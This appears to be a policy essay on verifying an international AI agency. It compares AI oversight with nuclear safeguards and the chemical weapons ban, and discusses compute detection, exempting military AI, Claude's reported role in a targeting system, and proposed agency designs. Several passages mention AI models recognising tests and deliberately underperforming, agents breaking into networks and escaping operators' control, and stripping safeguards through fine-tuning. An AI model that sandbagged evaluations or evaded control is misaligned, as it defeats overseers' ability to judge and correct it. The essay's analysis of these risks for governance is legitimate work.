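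Ten thousand H100 chips would need about 290 days to train a model that reaches California's training-compute threshold. Satellites should therefore be able to find a site that could train such a model within a year, unless its owner hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out well-hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records could help find hidden sites if utilities cooperate. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for an agency to check each one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

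People may be more useful than sensors for finding hidden sites, as a defector was in Iraq and a group of exiles was in Iran. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the methods closest to ready. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the US financial regulator's programme, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010 and protects them from retaliation. Such a programme would be much weaker where the government ran the secret project and could threaten an informant's family, so Scher suggests offering asylum to relatives as well.

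The hardware argument is convincing for today's largest training runs but weaker for research. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new techniques in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. Researchers often need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at full scale, and those are easier to detect. But each successful idea can reduce the compute needed for the next model, and therefore the size of the building that inspectors have to find.

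### After someone copies the weights

Counting chips can show where a company trained a model, but not where copies of the model went. If someone stole the model's weights, inspectors would still find all 30,000 chips in the data centre.

The thief would also need far fewer chips than the developer did. By the earlier figures for hacking agents, running 1,200 agents would take 1,200 chips about three days. Satellites would probably miss a site of that size, and the thief could instead rent the chips from several companies.

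When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them without having to steal them. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free software lets people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training, far below any compute threshold. Gomes argues that banning open weights would push people towards unsupervised sources and leave poorer countries dependent on foreign cloud companies. He proposes building checks into the chips that run the models.

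Such checks might eventually work in data centres, but they would not cover chips people already own. Gomes himself treats older hardware as a problem for any transition. The reply to Afina and Lewis largely fails for a published model that can run on a home computer.

Some inspection methods would still work on models that need specialised chips. Running millions of copies at once would require large data centres, which inspectors could find. An agency could also act before the weights leave the developer, by checking who has access to them, monitoring the data leaving the building and requiring tests before publication. These checks are closer to nuclear security than to safeguards, and they have to work the first time because nobody can recall a copied file.

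### Measuring material and judging ability

Physical measurements can settle disputes between governments that don't trust each other. A 1987 treaty between the US and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with neutron detectors, because the missiles carried different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this as a problem that experts could solve by measuring against an objective standard. There is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI in advance.

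Rost argues that a deeper difference is that inspectors can measure plutonium without being able to build a bomb, but have to be as capable as an AI model to judge what it can do. An agency could copy the IAEA's rules and staff structure and still lack the knowledge that makes nuclear inspections credible.

This claim is too strong for abilities that a model openly displays. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated company networks, its staff only had to see whether a model got in, and didn't need to be able to break in themselves. Similarly, a person can check a completed crossword without being able to solve it.

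Rost's argument is stronger for abilities that a model does not display. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but they can't prove that it lacks one. A model may fail because the tester gave it poor instructions or tools, or because it recognised the test and held back. To check for these causes, the tester would need to know how to get the model to perform at its best, and would probably need help from a second model of similar ability. The agency would have to obtain the second model from a company it inspects or build its own, then decide how far to trust that model's judgment.

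Nuclear inspectors also work with uncertainty, but they can estimate its size, even at a large reprocessing plant. Nobody can calculate a similar margin for the abilities that a test of an AI system might have missed.

An agency could still verify that the model a company released was the same one that had passed an agreed test. Inspectors could do this by comparing hashes of the weights, without evaluating the model themselves. The comparison would reveal if the company had switched models, but not if the model had deliberately performed below its ability during the test.

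## How do nuclear safeguards separate civilian from military use?

IAEA inspectors have good instruments but can use them only on material that is legally under safeguards, which depends largely on what the material is for. Safeguards cover uranium in a Japanese power station, for example, but not uranium in an American warhead.

### Two definitions of military use

The distinction goes back to the IAEA's Statute, which governments approved in 1956. Under Article II, the agency must ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance "to further any military purpose". Article III applies the same test to safeguards on material and equipment that the agency supplies. Safeguards are needed because peaceful nuclear technology is "closely coupled" with the technology for making weapons material, according to the IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's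 *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

Article III of the NPT has a narrower aim than the IAEA Statute. Members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards so that they do not divert nuclear energy from peaceful uses to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". A submarine reactor is military but not an explosive device, so the NPT does not forbid a navy from running one on fuel from outside the IAEA. Running one on fuel from the IAEA would break the Statute's rule against military use. Some governments, including those of Italy and the Netherlands, wanted to keep the option of submarine reactors when they negotiated the treaty.

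The NPT's export rule has a similar gap, since it doesn't mention exports for a military purpose that the treaty allows. Under the rule, a member may supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons "for peaceful purposes" only if the material will be under safeguards. A working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2000) calls this rule vital to keeping nuclear trade peaceful.

### Five states that choose what to open

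The NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only five countries qualify. Every other member must accept comprehensive safeguards, which also cover peaceful nuclear material it controls abroad. The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025, and 183 of these agreements were comprehensive.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. But in 1967, after West Germany and Japan complained about unfair competition, the US and the UK offered to open their civilian plants to inspection. The other three later made offers of their own. Under these voluntary-offer agreements, the state decides which plants are eligible, and the IAEA picks a few of them to inspect. The US excludes plants with "direct national security significance".

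A nuclear-weapon state can also take material back out of safeguards. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in NEI Magazine, quotes the IAEA's conclusion for 2024 about the five nuclear-weapon states, which allows for material that "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". Inspectors can check that a civilian plutonium store in Britain matches its records, but they never see the factories where Britain makes its warheads.

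If an AI agency copied this system, the US and China could decide for themselves which of their data centres to open.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors there check only particular plants and items. India divided its nuclear programme in two under a deal with the US, opening 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and keeping the other eight closed to them.

### Fuel for submarines

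Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, covers the military uses that the NPT allows. For example, a state without nuclear weapons can take material out of ordinary safeguards to run a submarine. It must first confirm that it has not promised to keep that material in peaceful use and that it will not use it to make explosives. The state and the IAEA then agree on when safeguards stop and start again. While the material is outside safeguards, the state must keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or to learn secrets about it.

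No state had completed such an arrangement by the end of November 2026. Canada announced plans for nuclear-powered submarines in 1987 but cancelled them two years later.

The exception could cover a lot of material for a long time. Inspectors normally aim to detect the loss of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, but the newest American attack submarines carry a single load of fuel for about 33 years. The amount is secret. Suppose that it is 500 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent:

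500 kg × 0.93 = 465 kg of uranium-235

465 ÷ 25 = 18.6 significant quantities

Eight such submarines would carry about 149 significant quantities, 14 times as much as Iran's missing stock.

### Australia

Australia plans to replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, a 2021 pact with the UK and the US. According to a critique circulated by the IAEA, nuclear-weapon states would be giving weapon-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons "outside of IAEA safeguards".

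The AUKUS partners reply that Australia will receive its reactors as complete, welded units, and that nobody could use the fuel in a weapon without processing it chemically in plants Australia does not have. This argument is strong for Australia, because it would have to take a submarine out of service and cut open the reactor to get at the uranium, and its two suppliers would probably notice. The argument would be much weaker for a country that made its own fuel.

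Australia and the IAEA have yet to agree on an arrangement. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) report on Australia, the main points under discussion are what inspectors may verify before the fuel leaves ordinary safeguards, how long the exemption lasts, and when safeguards resume. Inspectors had already visited the naval base and the planned construction site, and had taken environmental samples. In *Agenda item 11*, a statement to the Board on behalf of the three partners, Fox (2026) reported another round of talks in Australia in March 2026. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, says the pact bars the UK and the US from transferring any nuclear material or equipment until the arrangement is in place.

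Fox also promised that inspectors would be able to confirm that Australia had not diverted any declared material. This promise is hard to judge until the partners publish the details. Inspectors could seal a reactor compartment in port and check the seal when the submarine returned, or measure radiation from outside the hull. Either method would have to satisfy navies that want to hide the reactor's design and the submarine's movements.

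China puts AUKUS on the IAEA Board's agenda at every regular meeting and wants member states to have a say in the terms of the safeguards arrangement. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) called this political interference in confidential technical talks and said the finished arrangement would go to the Board "for appropriate action". The EU (2025) likewise expects Board members to respect the IAEA staff's right to negotiate with individual states.

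China is right that the terms matter to other countries, though it also has an obvious military interest in obstructing the submarines. As InDepthNews argues, the first arrangements will set precedents for any state that later wants nuclear-powered submarines. Iran, for example, told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to develop naval reactors.

### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil is designing its own submarine reactor and will make the fuel in its own plants, which are under safeguards. France is helping with the non-nuclear parts of the submarine. Brazil's safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, has an equivalent of paragraph 14 that explicitly mentions submarines and prototypes.

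Brazil sent the IAEA a proposal in May 2022. Inspectors have since been checking the design of a land-based prototype reactor, using a procedure that protects sensitive information, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) report on Brazil. Shimizu (2025), in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, noted that the technical talks had sped up. Brazil's arrangement, like Australia's, will go to the Board once it is complete.

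In September 2026, South Korea formally asked the IAEA for talks on safeguards for its first nuclear-powered submarine, which it wants to launch in the mid-2030s, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). The US has approved the plan, but the two governments have not settled who will supply the fuel. On 18 November, China's ambassador told the IAEA Board that the Board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors that fuel. The US replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026).

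### Physical evidence of purpose

Except with nuclear submarines, inspectors can usually tell a civilian programme from a military one because the two leave different physical evidence. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, far below the level for a bomb. If a plant's owner has declared only low-enriched reactor fuel and inspectors find even a few particles of highly enriched uranium, the owner has to explain them.

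The form of the material is another clue. Power reactor fuel is usually a ceramic oxide, pressed into pellets and sealed in metal tubes, whereas the uranium or plutonium in a bomb is metal. The time fuel spends in the reactor also matters. A power company leaves it in for several years to get the most electricity from it. An operator making plutonium for weapons would take it out much sooner, before too much plutonium-240 built up. Most power reactors have to shut down for refuelling, so inspectors would notice if they refuelled too often.

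None of these signs is conclusive. Some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and in 2021 Iran said it was making uranium metal for research reactor fuel. Inspectors therefore look for activity that doesn't fit what the state has declared.

Enrichment plants are the hardest to classify, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Engineers measure their output in separative work units (SWU). The work needed for each kilogram of product is

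SWU = V(p) + w × V(t) − f × V(s), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here p, t and s are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the starting material. For each kilogram of product, the plant uses f kilograms of starting material and leaves w kilograms of waste.

The table applies this formula to one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 percent. It assumes a plant that could produce 20 tonnes of fuel enriched to 4 percent a year, roughly what one large power reactor needs. The waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the first row and 0.71 percent, the same as natural uranium, in the other rows.

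| Starting material | Work still needed (SWU) | Time at this plant |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.71 percent) | 5,360 | 19 days |
| Reactor fuel (4 percent) | 1,380 | 5 days |
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent | 430 | 1.5 days |
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 110 | 9 hours |

A real plant would take longer than these times because its staff would first have to reconnect the centrifuges. But the proportions still hold, with about three-quarters of the work of making bomb material done by the time the uranium is ready for a power station. Inspectors can use the enrichment level to check what a plant has made so far, but that doesn't let them predict what its owner will do with the uranium later.

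The same figures help explain why Brazil's arrangement matters even though Brazil plans to use low-enriched fuel. Nobody could build a bomb directly from that fuel, but Brazil can enrich uranium. If fuel left safeguards and never reached a submarine, it could give a secret enrichment plant a long head start. Inspectors would therefore want to follow the fuel until the navy sealed it in a reactor.

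### The chemical weapons ban

Chemicals are even harder to sort into civilian and military than uranium. Phosgene was one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is legal in a waterworks, for example, but becomes a chemical weapon if someone packs it into a bomb to gas people. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical attack, and military uses that don't depend on poisoning people, such as toxic rocket fuel.

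Inspectors rely heavily on quantities because they can't measure intentions. The tightest limit, one tonne in total for each country, applies to sarin and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also visit ordinary chemical plants to check declarations. AI chips resemble chemicals more than plutonium, because they are common in ordinary business and their purpose depends on the user. But a limit like the one for sarin would be hard to set for chips, because companies have peaceful uses for hundreds of thousands of them.

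The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no member state to keep chemical weapons. Russia and the US had the largest declared stocks and, like all other members, had to destroy them. Russia finished in 2017 and the US in 2023, with international inspectors checking the work at military depots.

Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, including a military base. The other state can't refuse, although the organisation's Executive Council can block an abusive request by a three-quarters vote. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the state may cover equipment, put away documents and let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. It can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site, which gives it time to move some of the evidence.

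No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. A government that requested one might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

Equal rules were easier to accept for chemical weapons than they would be for nuclear ones, because gas is of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, and both Russia and the US kept their nuclear weapons. Equal rules also haven't guaranteed compliance. In March 2018, less than six months after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock, a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

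## Can civilian and military AI be separated?

A hospital might use an AI model to summarise patients' records and rank likely diagnoses. A targeting cell, the military team that proposes what to bomb, might use the same model to summarise intelligence reports and rank likely missile sites. Both could run identical copies of the weights on the same type of chip, or even in the same data centre. Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of highly enriched uranium, but military use of an AI model may differ from civilian use only in what users ask it to do.

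### One model with two kinds of user

Suppose the targeting cell has files on 1,000 possible targets, each 100,000 tokens long, and the model uses 500 billion parameters for each token. Reading all the files takes about 10^20 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 30,000 H100 chips does 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second, so it would need

10^20 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8 seconds

Chips usually work less efficiently when they answer requests than when they train a model, but even at a tenth of this speed the job would take under a minute and a half. An inspector watching the site's electricity supply would not notice it. The electrical current sensor that Kimpson tested can distinguish training from answering requests, but it cannot detect what the requests are about.

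Adapting a model for military work leaves a little more evidence, because the weights change. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published, to gather and process intelligence. They used a version with 13 billion parameters and about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record was 1,000 tokens long, one pass through them took roughly

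6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 8 × 10^18 FLOP

or less than six hours on one H100. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta couldn't enforce them against someone who already had the files.

Armed forces keep secret work on closed networks, often in data centres with special clearance, and some buy special versions of commercial models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced a set of Claude models for US national security agencies that refuse less often when given classified material. An inspector could therefore learn a good deal about who uses a building and why from contracts, network plans and staff clearances. But governments keep most of these records secret, and a company that sells to both civilian and military customers can train one model and adapt it for each.

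### How AI law leaves out the military

Most international rules on AI avoid the problem by excluding military use. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells one system to both hospitals and armies must still comply with the Act, although the Act does not cover an army's use of the system. A system made only for armies is exempt, but comes under the Act if a police force later adopts it for ordinary law enforcement.

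EU lawmakers explained in the AI Act's preamble that they excluded military AI because national security is the responsibility of each member state and because they considered public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence", a phrase from the organisation's founding statute of 1949. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. An intelligence agency's AI could therefore be exempt even if the armed forces didn't use it.

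The UN General Assembly limited its first resolution on AI, in March 2024, to systems in the "non-military domain". Its 2025 resolution on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue set the same limit. When the Dialogue opened in July 2026, Guterres said that it was about civilian AI, but that "AI does not respect that line". He said the same models and chips had already moved onto the battlefield (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

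These exclusions made agreement easier, and the General Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. Oddly, the exclusions also mean that the UN panel could study how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but would have had no mandate to do so if a military cyber unit had run the same agents.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The most advanced attempt to write international law on military AI is under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks concern autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The parties have discussed these weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

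Most governments want a treaty on AI weapons. On 29 October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to move on to negotiations. The US, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed a similar resolution in the Assembly in December 2024.

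Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. Russia replies that those laws already cover such weapons, and the US prefers voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a Review Conference, held about every five years. Peru's ambassador had proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years, ending in a draft protocol, the CCW's term for a binding set of rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed. He writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty, but the drafts he quotes are clear without his commentary.

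| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
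| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Under the final text, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding.

JURIST reported that the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The experts' task has advanced slightly, since they were previously asked to formulate elements of an instrument and are now supposed to write one. But the US or Russia can still veto whatever they produce.

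Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would cover only part of military AI. If a model proposes a thousand targets and an officer approves each one, the weapon is not autonomous under the usual definition. A narrower definition would exclude still more. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning only weapons that have several features at once, including that nobody can stop them after launch, so an army could argue that the ban did not apply to a weapon with an off switch.

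Other forums deal with military AI more broadly, though with less legal force. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted, and it has since arranged informal talks in Geneva. The same two countries started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed voluntary principles, but the US and China did not.

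### What is known about Claude's role in the Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage automatically. Google worked on it but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after employees protested. Palantir, a US data company, now supplies the main Maven system, which combines images with intelligence reports to help officers choose targets.

In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In March, the Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the system, that Maven and Claude had together suggested hundreds of targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

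Striking 1,000 targets in a day means one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them. If 20 officers were reviewing targets at any given time, each target could have had about 29 minutes of one officer's attention, and planners may have approved many of them before the war began. Still, at that pace, the phrase "a human decides" needs some detail about who the human is, what they see and how long they have.

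An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. In June, Amodei said a human makes the final decision on a strike. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

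The evidence shows that Claude, a model built mainly for civilian customers, ended up in a wartime targeting system, and that Anthropic's head could not say what it had done there. This is not enough to conclude that Claude chose the school. An international inspector with access only to Anthropic's offices would probably have learned no more than Anthropic's head knew.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

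The war began one day after the US government broke with Anthropic over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

Amodei refused to drop the two limits. He argued that today's models are too unreliable to control a weapon without human supervision, and that surveillance law does not yet account for what AI can do with data that agencies may legally buy. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, that the law already restricted both, and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates.

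On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law.

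The Pentagon's argument about authority is serious, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But the government objected to limits on two uses it said it did not intend. It seems unlikely to give foreign inspectors more say over its military AI than it would give an American supplier.

The dispute also shows that a promise about how AI will be used can be weak. Anthropic could write its limits into a contract, but it had little ability to check independently what happened on classified networks. It could also train Claude to refuse certain requests, which is easier to test than compliance with a contract. But a government that objected could buy a different model or use one with published weights.

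### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and China discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. After the first, in Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both under one item, and lists separately a memorandum on crisis communication that the two armed forces will conclude. Neither item refers to both AI and the military.

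The Chinese statement was one page long and had few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language account, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

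The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the claim about military decisions in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. He first said the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

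The first version would cover the automatic guns that several navies have used for decades to defend ships against incoming missiles. The second would probably allow those guns, as well as a drone that picks its own targets once a commander has launched the operation. Maven would satisfy both versions because an officer approves each strike.

Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). By contrast, when President Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, both governments' written summaries recorded that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is narrower and also has no inspectors, but because it is in writing, each side can quote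 it to the other.

Bessent's account may still be accurate. Two governments that fear an accidental war have good reason to keep people involved, and a private understanding can influence how generals plan. But an agency could not apply such an understanding without a written text. The Secretary-General raised the underlying problem again at the Security Council on 24 November, warning that the line between civilian and military technology "is blurring", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He called for independent oversight of AI risks and, separately, a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

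### An agency for civilian AI only

The simplest choice for an international AI agency is to exclude military AI, as the EU and the UN have done. Governments have repeatedly accepted this exclusion, and the five nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA inspectors on similar terms. If the US and China joined, the agency could set up inspections, train staff and build trust, and it might later extend all three.

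Excluding military uses would leave less unchecked than it might seem, at least for now, because private companies train the leading American models and sell them mostly to civilians. If inspectors had checked the training and testing of Claude as a commercial product, they would have checked much of what later went into the US military's Maven system. The agency would still have to cover any model that its developer also sells to civilians, as the EU's AI Act does.

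Excluding military AI from the agency's oversight could lead governments to move their riskiest work into military programmes. An army would probably want a model for attacking computer networks to lack the safeguards that customers get. The model could escape its operators' control as easily as OpenAI's agents did, and harm the same civilian networks. A government could also declare a commercial developer's data centre a defence facility just before a large training run. The agency could discourage this by requiring states to report how many chips they move to military use, even if it couldn't see how the military then used them.

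### An agency that also inspects the military

One argument for including military AI is that it is dangerous. Armed forces have reasons to give AI systems access to weapons, hide those systems from outsiders and deploy them before a rival does. It would make little sense for an agency meant to prevent catastrophe to inspect a company's customer service model but ignore a model that helps to run a war. Applying the same rules to military and civilian AI would also be fairer to countries without leading AI companies, which might otherwise face inspections that the strongest armies avoid.

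States have opened military sites to inspectors for nuclear arms control as well as for chemical weapons. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. The inspectors counted missiles and warheads, and both countries had the same access. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

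Recent evidence is discouraging for the option of inspecting military AI. At the Review Conference, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" for talks on one class of weapon, even though the wording did not mention inspectors. Inspecting software could also reveal more than counting missiles does, because someone who sees a targeting model's data and test results may learn how to deceive it. An agency that demanded this access from the start would probably have neither the US nor Russia as a member, and China might not join without the US. It could include states with smaller AI programmes, but those states are not building the most dangerous systems.

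### Rules for chips and training, whatever the purpose

A third approach is to apply the same rules to AI whether its purpose is civilian or military. For example, the agency could require both a navy's laboratory and OpenAI to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP. Lilienthal's panel reasoned similarly in 1946, when it classed uranium enrichment as dangerous whatever the owner intended.

This suits the technology better than a test of purpose. Chips and power lines look much the same whether civilians or the military use them, and a model that might escape control is dangerous whoever trains it. The US government already applies such rules to others. Since 2022 it has restricted chip exports to China largely by performance, because officials doubted they could keep chips sold to civilians away from the army. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence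 was the H200, according to AsiaOne.

Inspectors could also learn something about a military site by measuring its electricity supply from outside the fence. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example need 30 megawatts and reach 10^26 FLOP in 96 days. A base with a 3-megawatt supply could run only a tenth as many of these chips, so it would need about 960 days, or 320 days with chips that did three times as much work for the same electricity. Inspectors could therefore rule out a large, fast training run while learning almost nothing about what the base does. They could not rule one out at a military data centre with a 300-megawatt supply. The agency would then need to send someone inside, which brings back the argument over access, or accept that it could not check the rule there.

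Rules on training also do little to control how militaries use a model. Once the model exists, a unit that selects targets needs only seconds of a large data centre's time to run it, and limits on chips cannot guarantee that an officer properly reviews each target. Keeping humans in control of weapons requires a separate agreement, with written terms and records of who approved what.

Of the three approaches, purpose-neutral rules best address the danger of losing control of a new model, because the developer creates most of that danger before choosing a customer. Governments are more likely to accept a civilian agency, however. As long as armies buy their models from commercial developers, the two approaches would cover many of the same training runs. The difference in coverage will become much larger if a government starts training its own frontier models on military sites.

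## What designs have been proposed for an international AI agency?

Since 2023 researchers have proposed several designs for an international AI agency. They differ on what counts as a breach, whom the agency would inspect, whether it would cover military systems, and who would act on its findings. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the IAEA can't punish anyone itself, so designers of AI agencies have looked for other ways to put pressure on a government, such as trade bans and control of the chip supply.

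### Certifying countries, as in civil aviation

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Their main model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency whose auditors check how well each country supervises its own airlines and publish the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's supervision does not meet ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the US.

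For AI, the chain would have five steps:

1. The organisation writes minimum safety standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country puts the standards into law through licences. Trager and his co-authors suggest licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.
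3. The country's own regulator applies the law. A company must describe its training methods, data and hardware in advance, and the regulator checks that the run took place on that hardware.
4. The organisation audits the country. Its auditors look at the laws and at whether the regulator really enforces them, then grant or refuse a certificate.
5. Other countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They can also stop selling it chips.

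A country is therefore in breach when its government fails to supervise its companies. If one company broke the rules and the regulator dealt with it, the country could keep its certificate.

The suggested thresholds leave a gap. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100 chips would reach the threshold for models in

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

A data centre just too small to need a licence could therefore train, in about a month, a model that does need one. A company that trained the model without a licence would be breaking the law, but the data centre's operator would have no duty to report it.

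Trager and colleagues suggest strengthening the last step by requiring each country to impose the trade restrictions in order to keep its own certificate. Sanctions often fail because each government waits for others to bear the cost. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own access to other markets. But the arrangement could collapse quickly, because if one large market left, others might drop the restrictions too.

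The aviation record is encouraging, though better aircraft surely deserve much of the credit. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, with thousands of times as many passengers. Aviation rules are also easier to enforce than AI rules would be, because an aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away. A customs officer looking at a car can't tell whether its designers used an uncertified AI model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

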